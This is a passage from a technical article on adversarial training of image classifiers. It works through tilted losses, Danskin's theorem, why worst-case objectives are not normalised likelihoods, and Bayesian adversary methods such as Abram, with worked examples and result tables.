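With two perturbations, the tilted loss at γ = 10 is 2.23, already close to the worst-case loss of 2.30. With hundreds of input coordinates, γ must be far larger for the tilted loss to get this close.

Return to the linear classifier with 784 weights, and suppose that each has size 0.02 and that noise moves each pixel up or down by 0.25 at random. The worst combination lowers the margin by 3.92. For an input that the classifier gets confidently wrong, the NLL rises almost one for one as the margin falls. In that regime the tilted loss exceeds the unperturbed loss by (784/γ) log cosh(0.005γ):

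| γ | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 3.38 |
| +∞ | 3.92 |

Estimating the expectation from random draws is another problem, because the estimate cannot exceed the largest loss among the draws, whatever the value of γ. In this example, the worst of a million random perturbations would typically lower the margin by about 0.7. To get near the worst case, an algorithm has to use the classifier's gradients to find or sample harmful perturbations.

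Robey and colleagues compared several ways of training between the average and the worst case. One used a tilted loss, with γ chosen by cross-validation. Another used a loss from *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021), which replaces the exponential with a power, (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q). This loss ranges from the average at q = 1 to the worst case, so it does not include the exact likelihood. Robey and colleagues' own method minimises the average loss over the worst few per cent or so of random perturbations. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 8/255. Its last column is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations.

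| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct under 99% of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Tilted loss | 93.2% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| Power of the loss | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Worst share of noise | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |

Under attack, the tilted loss did better than noise augmentation but far worse than adversarial training. Robey and colleagues report that its gradients become unstable for neural networks when γ is large, and the linear example suggests that it would need a large γ.

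Of the methods compared, theirs did best against 99% of perturbations and worst against PGD, so resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to attack. They also proved a similar result for linear classifiers and two Gaussian classes. The accuracy a classifier must lose to become robust shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows if it may ignore any fixed positive share of the perturbations in an L2 ball, but not if it must resist all of them.

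### Adversarial training as a MAP estimate

The tilted loss reaches the worst case by changing the average over fixed noise, whereas Arce and colleagues change the noise and keep the ordinary average of a likelihood. A proposition in the 2026 version of their paper gives exact conditions under which their training-time model becomes adversarial training.

In that model, a channel turns each clean input xᵢ into a hidden perturbed input, which then determines the label. Let xᵢ*(θ) be an input in the perturbation set around xᵢ at which the NLL of yᵢ is largest. The proposition assumes that such an input exists and that one can choose among ties in a mathematically well-behaved way. Now let the channel put all its probability on xᵢ*(θ). The average over the channel has only one term, so the marginalised likelihood of the label is

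r(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) = p(yᵢ | xᵢ*(θ), θ)

With a flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to the product of these terms. Its logarithm, with the sign changed, is

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ*(θ), θ) = Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ + δᵢ, θ)

Any MAP estimate minimises this sum, so it solves the adversarial training problem exactly. In the two-perturbation example, the channel always selects the perturbation with p = 0.1, and the loss is 2.303. With only one possible output, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are equal, so the loss is the same at every γ.

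The proof is short because its assumptions simplify the general model. The point-mass channel removes the model's uncertainty about what the attacker will do, and the MAP estimate keeps only the peak of the posterior over parameters. Arce and colleagues call these two simplifications "simultaneous degeneracies". The flat prior is a milder restriction, since a Gaussian prior would only add weight decay to the objective.

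In the general model the channel depends on the clean input and θ, but here it must also depend on the label. Arce and colleagues justify this by noting that labels are available during training, but the terms r(y | x, θ) then need not sum to one over the labels.

They also tested what happens when the channel becomes random again. On handwritten digits, they trained one Bayesian neural network on a deterministic one-step attack and another on the same kind of attack with Gaussian noise added to its output. Both networks saw equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Under a 50-step PGD attack with L2 radius 2, accuracy was 14% for the deterministic channel, 67% for the noisy one and 6% for an undefended network. The deterministic baseline searched for its perturbations with a single gradient step, so it was some way from the worst-case channel of the proposition. The experiment therefore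 does not show how the noisy channel would compare with full PGD training.

### Danskin's theorem

In the proposition, the worst input xᵢ*(θ) changes with θ, but adversarial training omits the term for this change from the gradient of the objective. Danskin's theorem (1967), which is closely related to the envelope theorem in economics, gives conditions under which this is correct.

Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and that ℓ(δ, θ) and its gradient in θ are continuous. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over the set. If θ moves in a direction v, the rate at which φ changes is

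φ′(θ; v) = max over all worst perturbations δ* of v · ∇_θ ℓ(δ*, θ)

If there is only one worst perturbation, δ*, then φ has an ordinary gradient at θ, equal to ∇_θ ℓ(δ*, θ) with δ* held fixed. We can hold δ* fixed because a small change in θ shifts it only slightly, and a slight shift near a maximum has almost no effect on the loss. If δ* lies on the edge of the set, the loss may still increase outside the set, but the constraint prevents δ* from moving there.

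The three-weight logistic classifier with w = (2, −1, 0.5) illustrates the theorem. Its worst L∞ perturbation turned the input (1, 0.5, 1) into (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and lowered the probability of the label +1 to 0.755. With the perturbed input held fixed, the gradient of the NLL is −(1 − 0.755) × (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), or −0.184 for each weight. Differentiating the closed formula log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))) gives the same gradient. At these weights, a step of adversarial training is identical to a step of maximum likelihood on a data set containing (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) with the label +1.

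When several perturbations tie for the worst, the formula takes a maximum over all of them, and a direction lowers φ only if it lowers the loss under every one. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of the loss under them with respect to two parameters are (1, 3) and (1, −3). A step against the first gradient, in the direction (−1, −3), changes the loss under the second perturbation at a rate of −1 + 9 = 8, so the worst-case loss rises. The direction (−1, 0) lowers both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains the counterexample of Latorre and colleagues this way. A finite tilt avoids this problem because it weights tied perturbations in proportion to their noise probabilities. If those probabilities are equal, the gradient is the average of the two, (1, 0).

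Near-ties are probably common in neural networks, though exact ties may be rare. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost the same loss around each image, so even a small step in θ could change which one is the worst.

The theorem also requires a true maximiser, which PGD does not guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply, but notes that adversarial training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a zero gradient, so training stops making progress.

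Early results from Goodfellow and colleagues show signs of such inexact search. Their adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of the one-step adversarial examples made for it, but 19.6% of those made for an undefended network. A perfect search against the trained network would have caused at least as many errors as perturbations of the same size made for another network, so the one-step search must have missed some harmful perturbations.

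Goodfellow and colleagues worried that their training gradient omitted how the perturbation changes with the weights, because their attack uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. They tried smoother attacks that let the gradient include this change, but found them less effective for training. If the search for the worst perturbation were exact, Danskin's theorem implies that an infinitesimal step would not need to account for this change.

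### Frozen and recomputed perturbations

Danskin's theorem justifies the likelihood reading for one small step. That step changes θ, so the adversary computes new perturbations, and the next step is a maximum likelihood step on different data. There is no single data set whose likelihood rises throughout training.

One could create such a data set by computing the perturbations once for a reference network and storing them. The stored inputs do not change with θ, so the label probabilities at each input sum to one, and the training loss is a true NLL. A small example shows why this is a poor defence.

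Suppose a logistic classifier has one input and one weight w. The input is 0.1 when the label is +1 and −0.1 when it is −1. The adversary may shift the input by up to 0.25, which is enough to reverse its sign. At w = 1, the worst shift turns 0.1 into −0.15 and −0.1 into 0.15. If we keep these perturbed inputs fixed and fit w to them by maximum likelihood, w becomes negative, because negative inputs now go with the label +1. The likelihood keeps improving as w falls. Suppose training stops at w = −5.

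| Weight | NLL on clean inputs | NLL on stored inputs | NLL under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| w = −5 | 0.974 | 0.387 | 1.910 |
| w = 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The fit halved the NLL on the stored data but more than doubled the worst-case loss, and the fitted classifier gets every clean input wrong. The adversary used the labels to choose its shifts, so the stored inputs carry information about the labels that clean inputs lack, and the classifier learned to predict the labels from the shifts. The adversary can reverse the input, so the best defence is to ignore it by setting w = 0, but fitting the stored data does not favour that choice.

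Recomputing the perturbations and refitting to convergence does not help. At w = −5 the adversary moves 0.1 to 0.35, the next fit makes w positive again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that such alternation between best responses may fail to converge even for a linear classifier, although their game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is robust. EM can safely refit to convergence at every round because its fixed-q objective is an upper bound on the loss it minimizes, whereas the stored-data loss in adversarial training is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

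Recomputing the worst perturbation after every small gradient step works much better in this example. Starting from w = 1 with a step size of 0.1, w falls towards zero and then stays within 0.02 of it. For all linear classifiers, the training problem is convex, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the version of Danskin's theorem that applies. The gradient at any worst perturbation is then a subgradient, which substitutes for the gradient at a kink, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate lead to the minimum, though this is not guaranteed for neural networks.

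The more a neural network's worst perturbations change with its weights, the less useful frozen perturbations would be for training it. Experiments that test one network on perturbations made for another give indirect evidence of how much they change. Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples made for it, but only 40.9% of those made for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified about 64% of images correctly when the perturbations were made for another network, compared with 46% when they were made for the network itself. In both cases, perturbations made for another network were much weaker. As training moves the weights away from those of the reference network, frozen perturbations increasingly resemble perturbations made for another network. Both groups recomputed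 their perturbations throughout training, so these figures do not measure the robustness of a network trained on a frozen set.

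## Why the worst-case objective is not a normalised likelihood

Training evaluates the loss only at the observed label. The sum-to-one test covers every possible label, and the standard attack fails it because an adversary who knows the label would attack the image differently for each one. An adversary who knows the parameters causes a separate problem.

### What the perturbation may depend on

Suppose that the adversarial channel depends on neither the parameters θ nor the label, as with Gaussian noise of known variance. The perturbed input x′ and the label then have the joint probability

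p(x′, y | x, θ) = p(x′ | x) p(y | x′, θ)

The channel's density p(x′ | x) does not depend on θ, so it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and can be dropped. If x′ is recorded, it can be treated as an ordinary input. If x′ is hidden, averaging over it gives the marginalised likelihood, which sums to one over the labels.

If the channel depends on θ but not on the label, the marginalised likelihood still sums to one. But a recorded x′ is evidence about θ, so its density p(x′ | x, θ) has to stay in the likelihood. For example, suppose an attacker never sees labels and moves each coordinate by 0.25 to make the classifier less confident in whichever label it favours. With the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), this attacker turns (1, 0.5, 1) into (0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Someone who sees both inputs but does not know w can rule out six of the eight sign patterns without seeing any labels, because the signs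 of the weights must be (+, −, +) or the reverse.

The test-time defence of Arce and colleagues can use this kind of evidence. When a possibly corrupted input arrives, it reweights each sampled value of θ by how probable that value makes the input. On handwritten digits under a 50-step PGD attack with L2 radius 2, accuracy was 81% and NLL was 4.10 with this update, compared with 77% and 10.71 without it.

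The standard attack also depends on the label. It selects x*(y, θ), the input in the perturbation set at which label y is least probable. The marginalised likelihood of y becomes p(y | x*(y, θ), θ), so each label's probability is evaluated at a different input. Because the set includes the clean input, each of these values is at most the label's clean probability, and their sum is at most one. The sum equals one only if the classifier gives the same label probabilities throughout the set. The shortfall varies with θ, so no constant factor can normalise the likelihood.

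Perturbations computed against a reference network and then frozen depend on the label but not on θ. Fitting a classifier to the perturbed inputs is ordinary maximum likelihood, but if its probabilities are read as a model of labels given clean inputs, they need not sum to one. In the earlier one-weight example, the adversary moved the clean input 0.1 to −0.15 for the label +1 and would have moved it to 0.35 for the label −1. With these perturbations held fixed, the probabilities of +1 at −0.15 and of −1 at 0.35 sum to 0.88 when w = 1 and to 1.53 when w = −5.

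Perturbed inputs can be treated as fixed data if the perturbation does not depend on the model's parameters, and the probabilities sum to one if it does not depend on the label. The standard attack uses both the parameters and the label to choose the perturbation.

The proof that adversarial training is a MAP estimate lets the perturbation channel depend on the label, but in Arce and colleagues' graphical model the label depends on the perturbed input. Adding an arrow from the label back to the perturbed input would create a loop, and multiplying the conditional probabilities around a loop does not generally give a joint distribution. The algebra still identifies the minimiser of the adversarial loss, but the "posterior" being maximised is only a prior multiplied by exp(−loss).

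A random channel that still depends on the label, such as Arce and colleagues' learned attack generator, does not give a normalised likelihood either. Reversing the order, so that the clean input determines the label and the attack comes afterwards, gives a proper joint probability, p(y | x, θ) p(x′ | x, y, θ). But integrating over the hidden x′ leaves only the clean likelihood, p(y | x, θ), so the adversary no longer affects training.

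### The shortfall in logistic regression

In logistic regression, let m be the margin of the observed label at the clean input, and let c = ε‖w‖∗ be the most an attack can reduce it. The worst-case probability of the observed label is 1/(1 + exp(c − m)). The other label has margin −m, so its worst-case probability is 1/(1 + exp(c + m)).

On the decision boundary, with m = 0 and c = 1, the worst-case probabilities of the two labels are both 0.27 and sum to 0.54. With m = 2 and c = 1, they are 0.731 and 0.047, which sum to 0.778. The shortfall from 1, 0.222, equals the range over which the attacker can move the observed label's probability, from 0.731 to 0.953. This equality holds for any two-class classifier, including a neural network. The shortfall is small for confidently classified examples, at about 0.0001 when m = 10 and c = 1.

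Lowering the score for the observed label by 1 gives the two labels probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and raising it by 1 gives 0.953 and 0.047. Each pair sums to one, but the worst-case objective uses 0.731 and 0.047, which do not, because it takes the lower probability for each label. It is therefore an upper bound on the NLL for every channel that stays within the perturbation set and ignores the label. Adversarial training lowers this bound for all such channels at once, but the bound is not itself the NLL of any of them.

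### Dividing by the sum

An obvious repair is to divide each worst-case probability by their sum. With m = 2 and c = 1, the observed label then gets 0.731/0.778 = 0.939, which is higher than its clean probability of 0.881. The table keeps m at 2 and makes the classifier more sensitive:

| c | Worst case, observed label | Worst case, other label | Sum | Observed label after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
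| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.778 | 0.939 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.518 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.122 | 0.980 |

At c = 4, an attacker can make the classifier 88% confident in the wrong label, yet the repaired likelihood assigns the observed label a probability of 98%. The attack lowers the other label's probability by a larger factor, so dividing by the sum favours the observed label. As c grows, the log-odds of the repaired probability rise from m towards 2m.

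Training on the repaired loss can therefore favour sensitivity to perturbations, which the attack is meant to penalise. Suppose the classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) also puts a weight of 4 on a pixel that is zero in this image. The margin stays at 2, but with ε = 0.25 in the L∞ norm, c rises from 0.875 to 1.875. The adversarial loss rises from 0.281 to 0.633, while the repaired loss falls from 0.068 to 0.038. The repaired loss rises with sensitivity on misclassified examples, but a classifier that fits its training data well has few of those.

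A similar repair for data augmentation also removes the pressure towards smoothness. Besides the likelihood that averages probabilities, Nabarro and colleagues describe a second valid one, which averages the network's raw scores, or logits, over the perturbations and then applies softmax. Dividing exp(−averaged loss) by its sum over the labels gives the same result. In the running example with noise on the corners of the box, normalising changes 0.866 and 0.117 to 0.881 and 0.119, the clean probabilities. The noise cancels out, so training on this likelihood would be the same as training without noise.

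The cancellation is not exact for neural networks, but Nabarro and colleagues argue that averaging logits, compared with averaging probabilities, does much less to make the network itself insensitive to perturbations. When they trained ordinary networks on averaged logits and tested them on single unperturbed images, performance fell markedly as they used more copies of each training image.

### An extra outcome for the missing probability

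Another way to normalise the likelihood is to add a third outcome, "none", and give it the missing probability. The probabilities then sum to one for every θ. With m = 2 and c = 1, for example, they are 0.731, 0.047 and 0.222. The negative log-likelihood of an observed label equals the worst-case loss, so adversarial training is maximum likelihood for this model. However, "none" never appears in the data and still needs an interpretation.

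Bayesian deep learning has had a similar dispute over cold posteriors. One version of the method raises each label's probability to the power 1/T, with the "temperature" T below one, so the results sum to less than one. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) drew wide attention to the benefits of this sharpening. According to Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, Wenzel and colleagues noted that a class never seen in training could absorb the missing probability, but rejected the idea as incoherent. Kapoor and colleagues reply that including such a class is not necessarily unreasonable. They also suggest treating each label as 1/T observations of the same label. That alternative does not carry over to adversarial training, because the attack does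 not multiply every NLL by the same factor.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, interprets the extra outcome as disagreement among labellers. In this model, several people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If there are S labellers and each picks label y with probability p(y), they all pick y with probability p(y)^S, which is the sharpened likelihood with T = 1/S. The remaining probability is the probability that they disagree. This is a simplification, but the students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that including a wrong image was worse than leaving out a right one.

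A similar story works for adversarial training. Someone labels every perturbed version of an image, drawing each label from the classifier's probabilities but coordinating the draws so that the versions agree as often as possible. The probability that all versions get label y is then the lowest probability of y in the perturbation set. If an image enters the data set only when all its versions agree, "none" means that they did not. This also explains the odd behaviour of the renormalised likelihood. The value 0.939 is the probability of the observed label given that all versions agree, and a more sensitive classifier leads to more doubtful images being excluded.

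In Aitchison's model, whether an image survives the filter depends on θ, so its presence in the data set is evidence about θ, and the likelihood has to cover the image as well as the label. He warns against choosing a conditional probability, such as the renormalised one, just because it looks sensible. The rejected images also belong in the likelihood, but curators usually discard them, and calculating their contribution requires the unknown distribution of all images.

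Suppose a model has one weight, with a true value of 2, and every input is 1, so that 88% of the labels are +1. The adversary can shift the input by up to 0.5. With unlimited data, ordinary maximum likelihood recovers the weight of 2, but adversarial training converges to about 1.23, which gives +1 a probability of 77%. A weight of 1.23 is the intended answer under robust optimisation, but it is not a consistent estimate of how labels depend on clean inputs. If the data instead come from the filtered model, 73% of cases are +1, 5% are −1 and 22% are "none". Maximum likelihood with all three outcomes then recovers 2, while discarding the "none" cases and minimising the worst-case loss on the rest gives about 2.87.

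Aitchison could test his account because some data sets record disagreement between labellers. Galaxy Zoo 2 has about 50 volunteer classifications for each galaxy. He compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most, with similar class proportions in both sets. Cooling the posterior changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies and by only about 20% on the random ones. On CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each, the benefit of cooling almost disappeared when he trained on all the labels. A comparable test for adversarial training would need people to label perturbed images, including images they were unsure how to label.

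### Lower probabilities

One can also treat the unnormalised worst-case numbers as lower probabilities. A lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in a set gives to an event. Here the set contains the classifier's predicted distribution at every allowed perturbation. Lower probabilities may sum to less than one, and adversarial training picks the θ that maximises the lower probability of the observed labels. This reading fits well with Wald's worst-case tradition.

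It fits Bayesian inference less well. Bayes' theorem needs a single likelihood, and applying it to each distribution in the set gives many posteriors. The worst-case values also distort model comparison. With 100 independent examples at m = 2 and c = 1, their sum over every possible labelling is 0.778¹⁰⁰, or about one hundred-billionth, while a model that is insensitive to perturbations has a total of one. Treating these values as evidence would therefore penalise the sensitive model before any labels are observed, a preference that may be sensible but does not come from the data.

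### Attacks that ignore the label

The last repair changes the adversary. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed an attack that uses only the model's own predictions. It looks for the perturbation r within the allowed radius that maximises

KL(p(· | x, θ) ‖ p(· | x + r, θ))

This is the perturbation that changes the prediction most, regardless of the true label. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that the attack is "virtual" because it uses the network's own labels instead of real ones. The inner step of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training from 2019, maximises the same kind of divergence. Similarly, when the true label is missing, Arce and colleagues attack the label that the model predicts.

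In two-class logistic regression, all these attacks push the score towards the decision boundary. If the score is 2 in favour of +1 and c = 1, the probabilities of +1 and −1 become 0.731 and 0.269, which sum to one. When the observed label is +1, the loss is the same as in adversarial training. When it is −1, the label-free attack raises its probability from 0.119 to 0.269, whereas the standard attack lowers it to 0.047. The likelihood is valid, but the perturbation reduces the loss on misclassified examples.

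Training on this likelihood alone can favour mistakes. Suppose the observed label is +1 and c is held at 1. If the score is just below zero, the attack pushes it up and the label gets a probability of about 0.73, but if the score is just above zero, the attack pushes it down and the probability is about 0.27. A correct classifier needs a score above 2 to get a higher likelihood than one that is only just wrong.

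Virtual adversarial training avoids this problem by keeping the clean NLL and adding the KL divergence as a penalty. The clean NLL corresponds to a valid likelihood, and the penalty depends on the inputs and θ but not on the labels. Kapoor and colleagues have a similar factor in their model, which favours confident predictions on the training images without specifying the class. They interpret this factor as an input-dependent prior because it does not depend on the labels. The same argument would make virtual adversarial training a MAP estimate with a valid likelihood. Arce and colleagues take the stricter view that a traditional prior may not depend on the observed data at all, so they place smoothness penalties in a generalised posterior.

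The penalty also works on unlabelled images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reported the best results at the time for learning from partly labelled data on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Approximating the penalty's gradient took at most two pairs of forward and backward passes through the network.

### Whether validity improves predictions

The debate over data augmentation gives some evidence on whether a valid likelihood matters in practice. In a passage that Nabarro and colleagues quote, Izmailov and colleagues objected in 2021 that augmentation yields a "randomly perturbed log-likelihood" with no clean interpretation. Wenzel and colleagues had already considered whether "dirty" likelihoods, caused by practices such as augmentation, dropout and batch normalisation, explained why cold posteriors predict better. But cooling still helped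 when they modified an image network to have a clean likelihood, although they call that experiment slightly inconclusive. It also helped in their text classifier, whose likelihood was clean from the start.

Nabarro and colleagues later found that the effect survives with averaged probabilities, which supports the same conclusion. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that any one of augmentation, curated data or a bad prior could produce the effect on its own, so augmentation is not necessary.

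Part of the dispute is how much weight each perturbed copy of an image should have. Kapoor and colleagues show that the usual sampling algorithm, which draws one of K possible augmentations at each step, targets a posterior in which each copy's likelihood is raised to the power 1/K. They argue that this makes the model underconfident about its training labels, and that cooling the posterior compensates for it. An exponent of one would count every copy as a new example, but if all the copies are identical, 1/K is the right exponent.

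Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate the right exponent for a simple problem, estimating the mean of a Gaussian. If the data have variance σ² and each of B copies adds independent noise of variance η², the exponent that gives the correct posterior is

(η² + σ²) / (η² + Bσ²)

With ten copies and equal variances, this is 2/11, or about 0.18. That is between 0.1 for the usual algorithm and 1 for independent data, so the algorithm's posterior should be cooled, but by less than a factor of ten. The same question arises when training on each clean image together with an attacked copy.

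Kapoor and colleagues also derived a likelihood that accounts for the dependence between copies. It was much harder to sample from than the standard one, and in their experiments it had no significant benefit over sharpening the likelihood.

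## Adversaries that sample their perturbations

Standard adversarial training assumes an adversary that always finds the worst perturbation. A milder adversary draws perturbations at random, with harmful ones more likely to be drawn. Several researchers have described such adversaries in Bayesian terms, partly because sampling might be easier than maximising and partly to give adversarial training a probabilistic basis.

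### An attacker with a prior

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, give the attacker a uniform prior over the perturbation set and multiply it by exp(γ times the loss). The attacker then draws δ from the density

q(δ) = exp(γ ℓ(δ)) / ∫ exp(γ ℓ(δ′)) dδ′, for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ(δ) is again the NLL of the observed label. This is the reweighted density from the gradient of the tilted loss, with uniform noise.

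The defender is not Bayesian and looks for a single θ that minimises the average loss under the attack:

F(θ) = E_q[ℓ]

As γ goes to infinity, F becomes the worst-case loss of adversarial training. In the preprint of *How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024), Ding and colleagues placed this equivalence at γ = 0, but there the attacker ignores the loss and F is the averaged loss of noise augmentation. The journal version corrects the error.

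The attack uses the form of Bayes' theorem, but the factor exp(γℓ) is not the likelihood of anything the attacker has observed. At γ = 1 it equals 1/p, where p is the probability of the observed label, whereas the likelihood of that label is p. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the factor matches no particular noise model and compare it to Bayesian forgetting, a technique for removing the influence of some data from a posterior.

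This attacker also does not give the defender a valid likelihood, because the attack depends on the label. Take the earlier pair of equally likely perturbations, under which the label +1 has probability 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. With γ = 1, an attacker who sees the label +1 picks the second perturbation 90% of the time, which gives +1 an average probability of 0.18. An attacker who sees −1 picks the first perturbation 90% of the time, so −1 also gets 0.18. The two probabilities sum to 0.36 rather than the 1 that a valid likelihood requires.

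### The covariance term

To minimise F, the defender needs its gradient. Changing θ changes the loss under each perturbation, and it also changes how often the attacker chooses each one. Differentiating the density gives

∇q = γ q (∇ℓ − E_q[∇ℓ])

Putting this into the derivative of ∫ q ℓ produces the formula of Ding and colleagues:

∇F = E_q[∇ℓ] + γ Cov_q(ℓ, ∇ℓ)

The first term is the average gradient with the attacker's distribution held fixed, which equals the gradient of the tilted loss. The covariance accounts for the attacker's response. Equivalently, if the sampled perturbations stay fixed for one step, the defender takes a gradient descent step on their average loss plus γ/2 times the variance of their losses.

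With two perturbations, the covariance term equals γ q₁q₂(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(∇ℓ₁ − ∇ℓ₂). The table uses this formula for the pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| γ | F | Weight on the harmful gradient, attacker fixed | Weight on the harmful gradient, full formula | Weight on the harmless gradient, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.204 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 1.753 | 0.750 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
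| 1 | 2.083 | 0.900 | 1.098 | −0.098 |
| 2 | 2.276 | 0.988 | 1.041 | −0.041 |
| 5 | 2.303 | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.000 |

At γ = 1 the harmless perturbation has a negative weight, so the defender gains by making the classifier slightly worse on it. The attacker then chooses the harmless perturbation more often and the harmful one less often. In general, a perturbation gets a negative weight if its loss is more than 1/γ below the attacker's average loss. The tilted loss has only positive weights, so under it the defender never gains by making the classifier worse on a perturbation.

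The covariance term disappears in the worst-case limit, even though it is multiplied by γ. In the table, the attacker's probability of choosing the harmless perturbation falls like 9^(−γ), much faster than γ grows. In a continuous ball with one well-defined worst perturbation, the samples concentrate around it as γ grows, so their losses and gradients vary less. The covariance between loss and gradient typically shrinks like 1/γ², so the term with the factor of γ shrinks like 1/γ. This leaves the gradient at the worst perturbation with that perturbation held fixed, as in Danskin's theorem.

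As γ grows, the covariance term shrinks more slowly when perturbations have nearly equal losses. If two perturbations have losses that differ by about 1.5/γ, the term is still about 0.22 times the difference between their gradients, however large γ is. Mądry and colleagues found many maxima of almost equal loss around each image, so a sampler for a neural network might need a very large γ before the term is negligible.

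### Paying the attacker for variety

An earlier method, adversarial distributional training, avoids the covariance term. Dong and colleagues introduced it in 2020 because networks trained against one attack often failed against others. The attacker maximizes the average loss plus λ times the entropy of its distribution.

With this entropy bonus, the attacker's distribution is the best available response to θ, just as the worst perturbation is in Danskin's theorem. Dong and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for such distributions, assuming that the permitted densities are bounded and uniformly continuous. The defender can therefore hold the distribution fixed while taking a step. Ding and colleagues' attacker draws from the same density when λ = 1/γ, but F leaves out the entropy bonus. The density does not maximise the average loss alone, as a point mass would, so the defender has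 to account for how the density changes with θ.

In practice, adversarial distributional training limits which distributions the attacker can use. In the simplest version, the attacker draws each pixel's change from a separate Gaussian, passes the result through tanh and multiplies by ε to keep it inside the ball. Gradient ascent finds the means and standard deviations for each image. With k random draws per step, this takes about k times as long as training with PGD, so Dong and colleagues also trained a neural network to output the distribution directly.

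The samples were more varied than PGD's. Over 100 test images, the average L2 distance between adversarial examples for the same image was 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD with random restarts, at a similar attack strength.

### Training with particles

Drawing from q exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Ding and colleagues approximate it with Langevin dynamics, a random process that drifts uphill on the loss while noise jostles it:

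dδ = γ ∇ℓ(δ) dt + √2 dW

Here the gradient is with respect to the perturbation δ, and W is Brownian motion. The process bounces back at the edge of the ball. If θ stayed fixed, the distribution of δ would converge to q, but waiting for this after every change in θ would take too long. So their algorithm, Abram (Adversarial Bayesian Particle Sampler), updates the perturbations and the parameters together.

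For each training example, Abram keeps N perturbations, or particles. Each particle takes several noisy gradient steps from where the previous round left it, and any particle that leaves the ball is moved back inside. The classifier is then updated against the particles' average gradient plus γ times their sample covariance. Apart from the covariance, the procedure resembles PGD training with noise added to the search and the raw gradient in place of its sign.

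Ding and colleagues prove that, as the number of particles N grows, Abram approaches a limiting process with infinitely many particles. For inputs with more than four coordinates, their bound on the squared error shrinks like N^(−2/d), where d is the number of coordinates. For a 28-by-28 image, halving this bound would take 2³⁹² times as many particles. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee a small error at realistic values of N, though the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

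They also show that the limiting process converges exponentially fast to the minimiser of F. The proof requires the loss to be strongly convex in θ and the attack to have little influence on the defender's gradient. They verify these conditions for a modified linear-quadratic problem with a small enough ball, but say that strong convexity is unrealistic for deep learning.

For larger data sets, Ding and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, mini-batching Abram, which gives each image in a batch of 128 a single particle. The covariance is computed across different images instead of across perturbations of the same image, so the method gives extra weight to images with high losses, whether the attack or the image itself caused the high loss. They expect this version to stay close to the original dynamics only if the attacks on different images are similar.

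The table shows test accuracies from the preprint, with attacks of radius 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The comparison networks trained on examples perturbed by the fast gradient sign method with a random starting point. The Wasserstein attack limits how far brightness may move across an image, and the sampling attack draws a perturbation using Langevin steps.

| Attack | MNIST: Abram | MNIST: mini-batching Abram | MNIST: fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10: mini-batching Abram | CIFAR-10: fast gradient sign |
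|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| PGD | 78.2% | 95.9% | 98.9% | 11.2% | 43.7% |
| Wasserstein | 86.3% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 58.0% | 55.3% |
| Sampling | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 62.5% | 55.8% |

Against PGD on CIFAR-10, Abram's accuracy was about a quarter of the simpler method's. Abram was more accurate on clean images and against the two weak attacks, but most of its lead against those attacks was already present on clean images. Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram is weaker overall than the usual optimisation-based methods.

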